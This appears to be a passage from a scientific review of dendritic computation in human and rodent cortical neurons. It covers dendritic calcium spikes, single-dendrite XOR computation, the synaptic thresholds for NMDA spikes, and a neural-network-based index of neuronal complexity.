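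Magó and colleagues also showed that synapses can trigger these spikes. With NMDA receptors blocked, they used a laser to release glutamate at 20 neighboring spines and saw fast calcium spikes in five of ten dendrites, similar in amplitude to those triggered through a pipette. They found no such spikes in 12 neurons from CA1, a neighboring region of the rat hippocampus. Two types of pyramidal neuron in the rat can therefore differ as much as human and rat layer 2/3 neurons appear to, so it is risky to infer a species difference from one cell type.

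There is some evidence that similar spikes occur in living animals. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) imaged calcium in the soma and apical dendrites of CA3 neurons while mice ran through virtual corridors. Most activity in the dendrites coincided with activity in the soma, but some brief events were much larger in the dendrite. The researchers interpreted these as fast calcium spikes. The soma was often more active for a short time afterward. The researchers did not measure voltage, so the study does not show whether the damping seen in slices also occurs in a working brain.

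### The state of replication

A search of PubMed and the web found no reports from a second laboratory of dCaAPs in layer 2/3 neurons of humans, monkeys or rodents. The search may have missed studies, and the experiment is hard to repeat. The hippocampal recordings are independent evidence that a dendritic calcium spike can shrink as input gets stronger, but they come from a different kind of neuron.

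Later papers have nonetheless built on the original result. Hu and colleagues describe the dCaAP as a distinct signal of human cortical dendrites, citing only the 2020 study. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a 2026 simulation study, applies a dCaAP equation from previous work to three human cell shapes. Neither paper adds new recordings, so the measured human activation function still comes from 12 dendrites.

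## Simulations of the exclusive-or function in one dendrite

Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A point neuron with a threshold cannot compute it. Gidon and colleagues showed in a computer model that a human layer 2/3 dendrite could compute it, because the dendrite's calcium action potentials (dCaAPs) shrink when the input gets too strong. They did not show a living neuron computing XOR from synaptic inputs. Simulations of other neurons suggest that computing XOR or similar functions does not require a human dendrite.

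### Why a weighted sum cannot compute XOR

A function of on/off inputs is linearly separable if comparing some weighted sum of the inputs with a fixed threshold reproduces it. Suppose weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ did this for XOR, with an output of 1 whenever the sum reaches θ.

1. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output has to be 0, so θ > 0.
2. With either input on alone, the output has to be 1, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, which gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ.
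3. With both inputs on, the output has to be 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ, which contradicts line 2.

Most simple functions pass this test. With both weights set to 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. Two on/off inputs allow 16 functions, and *Anti-coincidence detection in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 neocortical neurons* (Soursou, 2019) lists 14 of them as separable. The exceptions are XOR and its reverse, which gives 1 when the two inputs match.

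A small network can compute XOR. One unit computes OR, a second computes AND, and a third fires when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers therefore traditionally thought of XOR as a task for a network. But the proof that a single unit cannot compute XOR assumes that the unit's output never falls as its total input grows, so it does not apply to a unit whose response rises and then falls.

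### A worked example

The following example is an idealized illustration, not a model of a real neuron. It assumes that inputs add up exactly, and it uses the average decay constant of 0.39 from Gidon and colleagues' recordings. Let x be the total input, in units of the smallest input that triggers a spike, and let a(x) be the size of the spike relative to its maximum:

a(x) = 0 for x < 1

a(x) = e^(−(x − 1)/0.39) for x ≥ 1

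The dendrite computes XOR if each input has strength 1 and the output counts as 1 when a(x) is at least 0.5. Either input alone then produces a full spike. Both together give x = 2 and a spike of e^(−1/0.39), or about 0.08, which counts as 0.

The result depends on how strong the inputs are.

| Strength of each input | Spike with one input | Spike with both | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Always 0 |
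| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | AND |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.21 | Always 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.08 | XOR |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | XOR |
| 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.01 | Always 0 |

The spike falls to half its maximum at x = 1 + 0.39 ln 2, or about 1.27. Each input alone must therefore lie between 1 and 1.27 for the dendrite to compute XOR. If each lies between 0.5 and about 0.63, their sum falls in that range and the dendrite computes AND. An input that shifts by more than about a quarter can change the function or silence the dendrite.

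Real synapses on the same branch usually have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, because each one raises the local voltage and so reduces the current through the others. XOR can still work with a fair amount of this reduction, because the two inputs together only have to exceed 1.27, not reach 2.

The example doesn't depend on the dendrite having branches or separate subunits. A point neuron with the same rising and falling curve would also compute XOR, which is relevant to how much computing power it takes to imitate such a dendrite. The dendrite detects a moderate amount of input, which matches XOR for two suitable inputs but not for every version of the function. Some definitions of XOR for three inputs require a 1 when all three are on, but three inputs of strength 1 would produce almost no spike.

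### The simulated neuron

Gidon and colleagues tested the idea in a model of a traced human layer 2/3 neuron. The dendrites were passive except at one compartment, 550 µm from the soma, where the researchers added an equation that imitated a dCaAP. Whenever the local voltage rose past −36 millivolts, the equation injected a spike-shaped current and then blocked further spikes for 200 milliseconds. The further the voltage was above that threshold, the smaller the current.

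Two pathways, X and Y, each had 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of the apical dendrite. Another 100 excitatory synapses, scattered over the whole tree, supplied background input. All the synapses were active 20 times per second. Either pathway alone triggered large dCaAPs of about 50 millivolts, while both together produced only small ones.

The researchers then added 20 inhibitory synapses to the same region and activated them along with both pathways, which restored the size of the dCaAPs. Inhibition usually makes a neuron less likely to fire, but here it lowered the voltage back into the range where the dendrite responds best. In the worked example, if inhibition cancels 0.8 of a combined input of 2, the remaining 1.2 gives a spike of 0.60.

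The simulation shows that synapses spread over a realistic dendrite, with background activity, can bring the voltage into the narrow range that XOR requires. It cannot explain why dCaAPs shrink or provide new evidence that they do, because the researchers wrote the damping into the equation. They had also built a model of the dCaAP from known calcium and potassium channels but did not use it here.

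Two choices in the model probably affect its results. The model uses a decay constant of 0.3 instead of the measured average of 0.39, which makes the damping sharper. In the worked example, this would shrink the spike from both inputs to 0.04 but narrow the range for each input to between 1 and 1.21. The model also makes the spike depend on voltage, whereas the recordings related it to injected current. Voltage and current rise together in a passive dendrite, but other channels in a living dendrite could prevent this.

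### From the dendrite to the soma

In this first version of the model, the XOR result is a voltage in the dendrite. With the length constant of 195 µm from the recordings, a 50-millivolt spike 550 µm from the soma would raise the voltage there by at most about 3 millivolts.

To see how the soma would respond, Gidon and colleagues moved the dCaAP site to 287 µm from the soma, raised the spike to about 60 millivolts and gave each pathway 35 synapses. They also tested two kinds of inhibition, one on the far apical dendrite and one on the basal dendrites.

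| Active synapses | Action potentials at the soma, per second |
|---|---|
| Pathway X | 1.7 |
| Pathways X and Y | 0.54 |
| Pathways X and Y, with inhibition at least 700 µm from the soma | 1.5 |
| Pathway X, with inhibition on the basal dendrites | 0.25 |

Adding the second excitatory pathway cut the firing rate by about two-thirds, and inhibition far from the soma restored most of it. Inhibition on the basal dendrites instead kept the dCaAPs from making the soma fire, without reducing their size. In the cortex, different types of inhibitory neuron target these two regions, so they could in principle raise or lower the cell's response to the same input.

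The change in firing is a much less reliable signal than the change in the dendrite. If action potentials came at random at these rates, the soma would fire at least once in a given second 82% of the time with one pathway active, and 42% of the time with both. One second of output from one cell would not distinguish the two cases well, so another neuron would have to integrate input over a longer time or from many such cells. The firing rates also leave the truth table incomplete, since they cover pathway X alone but not pathway Y alone.

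Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024) measured this loss in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*. They modified the model slightly and switched the two inputs on and off at random every 250 milliseconds for 100 simulated seconds. For each of the 400 windows, they recorded whether the dendrite spiked more than 10 times per second.

They then measured how much information the inputs carried about the dendrite's response. For a perfect XOR with random inputs, one input alone gives no information about the output, while both together give one bit, which is enough to determine it. In the simulation, neither input alone carried detectable information. Together they carried 0.46 bits with the dCaAP site far from the soma and 0.56 bits with the site closer. If errors were equally likely in both directions, these values would correspond to wrong outputs in about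 12% and 9% of the windows.

The soma did far worse, and Kořenek and colleagues measured only 0.04 bits for the dendrite's effect on somatic firing. Once they took the dendritic spikes into account, the two inputs carried no further information about the soma, so the signal passed entirely through those spikes, and most of it was lost on the way. The short windows probably explain part of this loss. At 1.7 action potentials per second, a soma fires on average only 0.4 times in 250 milliseconds, so many windows contain no action potential that could reflect what the dendrite did.

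### One dendrite, several functions

The number of active synapses can change which function the model computes. In a master's thesis based on an earlier version of the model, Soursou varied the number of synapses in the two pathways and recorded firing at the soma. The cell computed XOR with 120 synapses in each pathway and AND with 60. This matches the worked example, where reducing the inputs to about half their strength also turns XOR into AND.

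With 120 synapses in one pathway and 420 in the other, the cell computed OR. The worked example does not predict this, since so much input should damp the dCaAP. One likely explanation is that 540 excitatory synapses depolarize the soma enough to make it fire without a dendritic spike.

Soursou found the synapse numbers by trial and error, and some functions also required more background input. The thesis shows that suitable settings exist in the model, but not that a real neuron would reach or keep them. Synapses change strength with experience, and the dendrites that Gidon and colleagues recorded had different thresholds and decay constants. A neuron that used XOR would need some process to adjust each pathway to its dendrite.

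Gidon and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in which one neuron works like a network of logical units. The apical dendrite computes XOR with dCaAPs, the basal and tuft branches compute AND with NMDA spikes, and the soma combines the results with AND or OR. They based this scheme on their recordings and earlier work on dendrites, but their simulations tested only the dCaAP part.

The recordings come closest to XOR in the four cells that fired less when the researchers injected more current into the dendrite. But each cell received one current through a pipette rather than two separate inputs. A direct test would activate one group of synapses on a human dendrite, then another, then both. A positive result in a slice still wouldn't show whether neurons use this function in the brain. In a news item that ECN Berlin republished, Matthew Larkum said that information is missing about how these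 dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

### Other neurons that could compute XOR

The idea that one neuron could compute XOR is much older than the human recordings. In the early 1990s, *Nonlinear Pattern Separation in Single Hippocampal Neurons with Active Dendritic Membrane* (Zador, Claiborne and Brown) simulated a hippocampal pyramidal neuron with a "cold spot" where two dendritic branches met. The spot contained calcium channels and calcium-activated potassium channels. Moderate input made the soma fire, but stronger input let in enough calcium to open the potassium channels, which suppressed firing.

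In sample runs, the cell fired only when between about 20 and 60 synapses were active. Without the cold spot, more input always made firing more likely. With one pathway on each branch, the cell computed a noisy version of XOR: it was likely to fire if exactly one pathway was active and unlikely to fire if both or neither were. The channels resemble those that Gidon and colleagues later proposed for the dCaAP. Zador and colleagues had no direct evidence that the two types of channel occur together in this way, and called the cold spot their main untested assumption.

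The shrinking calcium spikes that Magó and colleagues recorded in the rat hippocampus make a similar mechanism plausible outside humans. Their decay constant of 0.47 also gives XOR in the worked example. Two inputs of strength 1 produce a spike of 0.12, and XOR holds when each input is anywhere between 1 and 1.33. If the human curve is evidence that a dendrite can compute XOR, then the rat curve is too.

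Neurons with ordinary dendritic spikes could also compute XOR, using two branches. One branch could respond to X unless Y inhibits it, the other could respond to Y unless X inhibits it, and the soma could fire when either branch does. Excitatory neurons do not inhibit their targets directly, so this would require additional inhibitory neurons. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, note that the human type of response could produce XOR in a single compartment, while the more common S-shaped responses would need two. The human dendrite would then need one fewer compartment and less wiring, but it would not compute anything that other neurons cannot.

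### Functions that resemble XOR

XOR is one of many functions that are not linearly separable, and feature binding is another. Suppose a neuron receives one input for each of four features and should fire for a green triangle and an orange square, but not for a green square or an orange triangle. Cazé (2022) gives a short proof in *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* that a weighted sum cannot do this. The weights of each preferred pair must add up to at least the threshold θ, so all four weights must add up to at least 2θ. But the weights of each other pair must add up to less than θ, so the same four weights must also add up to less than 2θ.

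Dendrites can solve this problem without producing any spikes. The current through an excitatory synapse shrinks as the local voltage approaches about 0 millivolts, so when one input has already depolarized a thin branch, a second input there adds little. Suppose each branch can contribute at most one unit to the soma, however many of its inputs are active. If green and square contact one branch, and orange and triangle contact another, then each preferred pair activates both branches and contributes two units. Every other pair activates only one branch and contributes one unit, so a threshold between one and two units separates the preferred pairs from the others.

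In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) added one saturating or spiking subunit to a simple threshold neuron and searched by computer for every function the neuron could then compute. With four inputs, either kind of subunit allowed three functions that a weighted sum cannot produce. With six inputs, there were at least about 9,000 such functions. They also simulated a cerebellar stellate cell, an inhibitory neuron with passive dendrites. It fired more often when two groups of inputs contacted different dendrites than when they contacted the same one.

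This kind of saturation does not produce XOR from excitatory inputs alone. XOR requires that switching on a second input switches the output off. Cazé and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if no synapse inhibits the cell and no response falls as input rises. The dCaAP is therefore unusual in letting excitation reduce a response without an inhibitory synapse. But a neuron can compute more than a weighted sum without this property.

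Bicknell and Häusser asked whether a neuron could learn such a function without researchers choosing its synapses. They modeled a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex, with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random. A learning rule changed the strength of each synapse according to its timing and the local voltage, and the cell received an outside signal indicating how well it had performed. The task was feature binding with two colors and two shapes, each represented by a pattern of active synapses.

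After training, the model with voltage-dependent NMDA receptors classified 81% of the cases correctly. A version with passive dendrites reached 78%, and a point neuron reached 53%, close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from spreading the synapses over a dendritic tree. The NMDA receptors added little accuracy but made the cell more robust to noise. The model's dendrites came from a mouse and did not produce dCaAP-like spikes.

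The point neuron did much better when the timing of the inputs also carried information. On a harder version of the task, with seven features of each kind, it scored 62% when only the average firing rates mattered, while the neuron with NMDA receptors scored 73%. When the inputs arrived in short, precisely timed bursts, the point neuron scored 89% and the neuron with NMDA receptors scored 90%. Whether a function requires dendrites may therefore depend on how the inputs encode information.

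*Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, by Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025), extends the result to a different kind of cell, a simulated neuron from the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex. The neuron learned feature binding from local calcium levels and a reward signal. None of these studies trained a neuron that had the human dCaAP. Bicknell and Häusser suggest doing so with a detailed model to find out whether the dCaAP would help with anything besides XOR.

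## Synaptic stimulation and the threshold for NMDA spikes

Human layer 2/3 neurons can produce NMDA spikes, but researchers disagree about how much input this takes. Simulations suggest that a human neuron can support about 25 independent NMDA spikes, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. In experiments, one group triggered NMDA spikes in only a quarter to a third of human cells, while another found NMDA-driven responses in all parts of the human dendritic tree.

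### How clustered inputs add up to more than their sum

Excitatory synapses usually have AMPA receptors, which open at any voltage, as well as NMDA receptors, which magnesium blocks at rest. Modelers often write the unblocked fraction of NMDA receptors at a voltage V as

B(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 [Mg] e^(−γV))

where [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimoles per liter, and γ sets how steeply the block depends on voltage. The size of the current is B times the synapse's largest NMDA conductance times the distance of V from 0. The table uses a magnesium concentration of 1, a γ of 0.077 per millivolt and a conductance of 1.31 nanosiemens (nS), the values that Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018), in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, chose for human synapses.

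| Local voltage | Unblocked fraction | Current into the cell |
|---|---|---|
| −86 mV | 0.5% | 0.5 pA |
| −60 mV | 3% | 2.7 pA |
| −40 mV | 14% | 7.4 pA |
| −20 mV | 43% | 11.4 pA |
| 0 mV | 78% | 0 pA |

As the voltage rises from −86 to −20 millivolts, the NMDA current grows about twentyfold, while an AMPA current would fall by 77%. If enough neighboring synapses are active together, their AMPA currents raise the voltage, which increases the NMDA currents, which raise the voltage further. The process levels off near 0 millivolts, where the current disappears. In *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model*, Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011) give a typical NMDA spike size of 40 to 50 millivolts. They add that the spikes probably stay close to the active synapses because the receptors also need glutamate.

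An NMDA spike may either die out where its branch joins another or spread to the soma, according to the review *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*. If it dies out, whether the neighboring branch produces its own spike depends on that branch's inputs. Researchers therefore count dendritic subunits by the number of places where NMDA spikes can occur without merging.

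### The model-based case for more subunits

Eyal and colleagues reused the six human layer 2/3 neurons from their 2016 capacitance study and kept the disputed membrane capacitance of about 0.5 µF/cm². The model dendrites had NMDA receptors but no other voltage-dependent channels.

To estimate the AMPA strength, the researchers used recordings from ten connected pairs of human neurons. An EPSP from a remote synapse rises and decays more slowly at the soma, so they compared the shapes of recorded and simulated EPSPs to estimate how far the synapses were from the soma, which came to about 140 µm. They then adjusted the synaptic strength until the simulated EPSPs matched the recorded ones. This gave an average AMPA conductance of 0.88 ± 0.70 nS per contact, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 nS in rodents. They had no tracings of these ten cells, so they modeled all of them on another human neuron. They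 also assumed five contacts per connection, a number taken from rodents.

To model the NMDA receptors, the researchers electrically stimulated axons near the apical dendrites of three human cells and recorded the response at the soma before and after blocking AMPA receptors. On a full model of one of these cells, a computer tried 60,000 arrangements of 15 to 30 synapses, and the researchers chose a typical set of values from the best fits. The NMDA conductance was 1.31 nS per contact, compared with about 0.4 nS in rodent models. The same values fitted the other recorded responses.

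Eyal and colleagues concluded that the NMDA conductance depends more steeply on voltage in humans than in rodents, because their γ of 0.077 is higher than the 0.062 in a widely used model from 1990. But they note that 0.077 is within the range found in rodents. In the formula above, a higher γ makes the unblocking more abrupt but leaves fewer receptors unblocked at any voltage below zero (14% at −40 millivolts, compared with 23% for a γ of 0.062), so it doesn't necessarily make a spike easier to trigger.

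In the simulations, a local voltage above −40 millivolts for at least 20 milliseconds counted as an NMDA spike. Triggering one took an average of 20 ± 10 synapses within a 20 µm stretch of dendrite, or 14 ± 8 on the end branches. Models of rodent dendrites had given similar numbers. In these models, stronger synapses and a lower capacitance offset the larger size of human dendrites.

A 20 µm stretch of human dendrite may have fewer than 20 synapses. It would have only about 18 on average at the density measured with electron microscopy, and even activating all of them at once might not trigger an NMDA spike. Human dendrites may need clusters of synapses that span more than 20 µm, unless the higher densities measured with light microscopy are right.

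To count subunits, Eyal and colleagues placed clusters of synapses on the end branches and looked for the largest possible number of simultaneous NMDA spikes. They counted two spikes as independent if the voltage at the fork between them stayed below −40 millivolts. The human models supported 24.8 ± 4.4 independent spikes (six cells) and the rat models 13.7 ± 2.1 (three cells), mainly because human neurons have more basal end branches (about 45, compared with 31 in rodents) and these branches are longer.

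The count of 25 subunits describes the simulated tree and does not measure how many a living neuron uses. At 14 synapses each, 25 simultaneous NMDA spikes would require about 350 synapses. In the same human models, about 135 synapses gave the cell a 50% chance of firing, whether they were scattered or in clusters of 20. So a real cell would probably fire long before all its subunits were active. Eyal and colleagues regard 25 as a lower limit, because branches that interfere with each other when active together could still work separately at different times. They also note that the count would change in a living brain, where constant background input makes the membrane leakier.

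### From subunits to memory capacity

Eyal and colleagues also estimated how much information a neuron could store in the arrangement of its synapses, with the same kind of formula that Kanari and colleagues later used for nonlinear branches. They obtained about 234,000 bits for a human neuron with 30,000 synapses and 25 subunits, and 63,000 bits for a rat neuron with 10,000 synapses and 14 subunits. The human capacity is 3.7 times as large. (Shapira and colleagues later described the increase as tenfold, which does not match this calculation.)

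Most of the human neuron's advantage comes from the assumed number of synapses. With 30,000 synapses but only 14 subunits, the formula gives 189,000 bits, so going from 14 to 25 subunits raises capacity by only about a quarter. Electron microscopy gives estimates of 15,000 synapses for the human neuron and 12,000 for the rodent one. With those numbers, and still 25 subunits for the human neuron and 14 for the rodent one, the human capacity is only about 1.5 times as large.

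### Fewer NMDA spikes in human cells than in mouse cells

In *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) recorded from the soma of living neurons and stimulated thin dendrites about 150 µm away, increasing the stimulus strength step by step. If a dendrite produces an NMDA spike, the response at the soma should jump at some point instead of growing steadily. APV, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, should remove the jump.

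In one experiment, the researchers released glutamate from a fine pipette next to basal and oblique dendrites and saw NMDA spikes in 3 of 9 human cells. In another, they electrically stimulated axons next to basal dendrites in human and mouse tissue, mostly or entirely from the temporal cortex. They saw NMDA spikes in 2 of 8 human cells and 11 of 15 mouse cells. The difference was statistically significant (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04), but it would not have been if one more human cell had produced an NMDA spike.

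The test also depends on how strongly the researchers stimulated each cell. An electrode in the tissue activates an unknown number of synapses, so a cell that showed no NMDA spike might have produced one with more input. The experiment therefore suggests that human dendrites have a higher threshold, not that most of them lack NMDA spikes. The mice were six to eight weeks old and the patients were adults, many of whom had probably taken medication, so species might not be the only cause of the difference.

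To explain the difference, the researchers simulated one human and one mouse neuron, giving both identical synapses and a capacitance of 1 µF/cm². The human neuron needed about twice as many synapses to trigger an NMDA spike. Its basal dendrites were 1.34 µm thick at the stimulated distance, compared with 0.72 µm in the mouse neuron. The researchers then varied one property at a time in a simpler model with a soma and a single dendrite. Thickening the dendrite from 0.75 to 1.25 µm roughly doubled the threshold, while length, capacitance, membrane resistance and resting voltage had smaller effects.

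Cable theory predicts an effect of about this size. The current needed to produce a given voltage in a long dendrite is proportional to the diameter to the power 1.5, because more current flows away along the inside of a thicker dendrite and leaks out through its membrane. Increasing the diameter from 0.75 to 1.25 µm raises this current by a factor of 2.15.

It is less certain that human dendrites are generally thicker at the stimulated distance. Kanari and colleagues found that human and mouse dendrites had similar average thickness beyond about 150 µm, and Testa-Silva and colleagues compared thickness in only one model neuron per species. In their simulations, the difference in threshold also shrank toward the branch tips, where Eyal and colleagues placed most of their subunits.

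The two sets of simulations conflict less than they seem to. Testa-Silva and colleagues gave both species an AMPA conductance of 0.25 nS and an NMDA conductance of 0.5 nS per synapse. The human synapses in the 2018 models were nearly three times as strong, although their currents were briefer. If each human synapse is at least twice as strong as a mouse synapse, a human dendrite could need twice the total conductance for an NMDA spike without needing more synapses than a mouse dendrite.

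### Stronger connections between human neurons

Hunt, Leibner and colleagues (2023), in *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons*, compared connected pairs of layer 2/3 neurons from the human temporal cortex and the matching area in mice. Human connections were three times as strong and never failed to produce a response, while mouse connections failed 25% of the time. The researchers used a model to estimate that the synaptic conductance and the voltage change in a spine were three to four times as large in humans.

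The model also predicted that a single human connection would activate NMDA receptors, and recordings confirmed this. The receptors made the EPSP larger and longer in human pairs but not in mouse pairs. Eyal and colleagues had assumed that a single connection hardly activates NMDA receptors. If the receptors do contribute, the 2018 estimate of AMPA strength may be somewhat too high.

The size of the difference in connection strength between humans and mice depends on the recording conditions. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) lists the median EPSPs from this comparison as 1.12 millivolts in humans and 0.38 in mice. Another laboratory found human medians of only 0.18 to 0.48 millivolts, depending on the layers connected. It used 1.3 millimoles of calcium per liter instead of 2, and synapses release less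 glutamate when calcium is low. The lower concentration is closer to that of human cerebrospinal fluid, which can be as low as 1.2. According to de Kock and Feldmeyer, both laboratories still found stronger connections in humans than in mice.

There is also anatomical evidence that human synapses are stronger. Tore and colleagues report that contacts from human pyramidal cells onto inhibitory neurons have about six sites that can release transmitter, compared with 1.6 in rats. Contacts between pyramidal cells may not differ as much.

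Strong connections do not necessarily make NMDA spikes easier to trigger, because an NMDA spike needs many active contacts on the same branch and the contacts from one neuron may be spread over several. The connections that Eyal and colleagues modeled were also mostly near the soma, and synapses on remote branches may have a different strength. Testa-Silva and colleagues stimulated real human synapses, at their actual strength, and still saw fewer NMDA spikes than in mice.

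### Releasing glutamate at chosen spines

Two-photon glutamate uncaging lets an experimenter activate a known number of spines. The fluid around the cell contains glutamate attached to a molecule that keeps it inactive. A laser pulse next to a spine breaks the bond and frees the glutamate. In *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Yoon (2024) used this method on layer 2/3 neurons while recording from the soma and imaging calcium in the stimulated branch.

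The study includes 172 human cells from 22 patients, but most of the cells were used only to measure general electrical properties. The average responses to uncaging come from 60 branches: 20 basal, 16 oblique and 24 in the apical tuft. On each branch, Yoon activated up to 35 spines over about 30 to 50 µm, at intervals of 0.12 milliseconds.

Yoon measured the EPSP from each spine alone and added these EPSPs to get the expected response to stimulating the spines together. Suppose each spine alone produces 0.3 millivolts at the soma. Thirty spines should then produce 9 millivolts, and a measured response of 12 millivolts would be a gain of 1.33. The threshold was the expected response at the soma when calcium first appeared in the branch. If calcium first appeared with 20 spines in this example, the threshold would be 6 millivolts.

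Basal, oblique and tuft branches all produced responses larger than the sum of their inputs, with the slow time course and calcium entry typical of NMDA receptors. Yoon concluded that all dendrites of these human neurons are equally capable of such responses. The 2022 results, in which most human cells showed no NMDA spike, seem to conflict with this, but a response larger than the sum of its inputs is a less demanding criterion than a clear jump at the soma, and Yoon could activate many neighboring spines on one branch.

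The threshold fell linearly with distance along the dendrite from the synapses to the apical trunk. Across 45 branches, the slope was about the same for basal, oblique and tuft branches (p = 0.94 for a difference). Distance to the soma predicted the threshold much less well. Yoon found the same pattern in 27 branches of layer 5 neurons and 31 branches of layer 2/3 neurons from rats.

The threshold in this study is the voltage that the inputs would add up to at the soma when the branch starts to respond nonlinearly, so a low threshold does not necessarily mean that a branch needs few synapses. The threshold is low for a remote branch partly because each EPSP fades on the way to the soma. Close to the trunk, the threshold can be so high that the soma fires first and hides any nonlinear response. Yoon suggests that this could explain why some researchers found only simple addition in the oblique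 dendrites of mice.

Yoon suggests that the distance rule may arise because EPSPs fade at a similar rate along all thin branches but only a little along the apical trunk. This is hard to reconcile with Gidon and colleagues' measurements in human apical dendrites, which gave a length constant of 195 µm toward the soma. With fading that strong, tuft inputs should have a much lower threshold at the soma than basal inputs at the same distance from the trunk. Yoon leaves open the possibility that voltage-dependent channels in the trunk boost signals from the tuft.

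The experiment also bears on the dendritic calcium action potentials (dCaAPs) that Gidon and colleagues reported. An exclusive-or function would require the response to shrink as more spines became active, but Yoon did not see this when activating tuft synapses. Yoon recorded only from the soma and stimulated one tuft branch at a time, often too weakly to make the soma fire, so the result is not a direct failure to replicate dCaAPs. But it is evidence from synapse-like input, which the original recordings did not include.

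### Tissue from tumor and epilepsy patients

Yoon compared neurons from five tumor patients and 17 epilepsy patients, all from cortex that clinicians considered healthy. At the same distance from the trunk, the threshold for NMDA spikes was higher in the epilepsy group, but the slope was similar. These neurons also had a lower input resistance, needed more current to fire and fired less. Their action potentials were about 15% wider.

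Age could account for some of these differences. The tumor patients were 55 to 72 years old and averaged 65, while the 11 epilepsy patients whose ages Yoon lists averaged 33. One epilepsy patient also supplied 43 of that group's 129 cells, some of them recorded up to 120 hours after surgery. Many of the epilepsy patients took several drugs that act on neurons. The comparison shows that tissue source can affect the threshold, but not whether epilepsy itself is responsible.

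### What experiment would decide

The studies measured different things, which makes their thresholds hard to compare.

| | Eyal and colleagues | Testa-Silva and colleagues | Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Simulated synapses | Electrical stimulation of axons | Glutamate released at chosen spines |
| Main samples | 6 human and 3 rat models | 8 human and 15 mouse cells | 60 human and 58 rat branches |
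| Measure | Synapses per spike, number of subunits | Share of cells with an NMDA spike | Expected voltage at the soma |
| Result | Similar threshold, more human subunits | Higher human threshold | Same distance rule in humans and rats |

Yoon's distance rule does not show that human and rat branches need the same number of synapses. To test this, one laboratory would have to uncage glutamate on human and rodent branches at matched distances from the trunk, measure each branch's thickness, and count the spines needed for an NMDA spike. Equally strong stimulation in both species would test the effect of the dendrite, and repeating the experiment with each species' natural synaptic strength would test whether stronger human synapses make up for thicker branches. A voltage-sensitive dye in the branch would show the spike where it starts, before it fades.

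The cells would also need careful matching. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* describes great diversity within this cell class, and the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* lists differences between patients and between surgical sites as a major difficulty. Using adult animals and several patients from each clinical group would help separate the effects of species, age and disease.

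A higher threshold in human neurons would be compatible with the count of 25 subunits, because a neuron can have more subunits that each need more input. Testing the count requires stimulating two branches separately and then together. The branches are separate subunits if an NMDA spike on one barely changes the number of active spines needed to trigger one on the other. Researchers would have to repeat this for many pairs of branches in both species, because the present counts come from models, as do the synapse values that later simulations use to score a neuron's complexity.

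## Neural networks trained to imitate human and rat neurons

A count of dendritic subunits depends on what modelers accept as a separate spike, and it doesn't capture how the subunits interact. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues proposed a more general measure, the Functional Complexity Index (FCI). They trained an artificial neural network to predict when a simulated neuron would fire, and gave the neuron a higher score the worse the predictions were. Human neurons scored higher than rat neurons, but most of the difference comes from disputed assumptions about human synapses.

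The study first appeared as a preprint. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

### From a simulated neuron to an accuracy score

The researchers built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, with three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. All 24 models had the same membrane properties, including a capacitance of 1 µF/cm². Each had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometer of dendrite. The rat models used synapse settings from an earlier model of rat cortex, while the human models used settings that Eyal and colleagues fitted to human recordings in 2018.

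Every synapse then fired at random, at a rate that rose and fell over time. For each cell, the researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations, about 1.4 days of activity. They adjusted the input so that every cell fired once per second on average, because differences in firing rate could affect the scores.

The artificial network was a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units. This type of network slides the same weights along a recording to make a prediction for each moment. It received the same synaptic input as the simulated neuron and had to reproduce the voltage at the soma and predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron fired. The researchers trained it on 10,000 of the simulations and tested it on 1,000 others. They did this three times for each cell, starting from different random weights each time.

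For every millisecond, the network produces a number that is higher when a spike is more likely. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher number than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

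### What the index means

The FCI converts this accuracy into a score that rises as the network gets worse:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The score is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. The researchers gave these AUC values as the typical range for networks of this kind. The table shows the calculation for their example, a human and a rat neuron from layer 2/3.

| | Human | Rat |
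|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99277 | 0.99763 |
| 1 − AUC | 0.00723 | 0.00237 |
| 1000 × (1 − AUC) | 7.23 | 2.37 |
| FCI | 0.429 | 0.188 |

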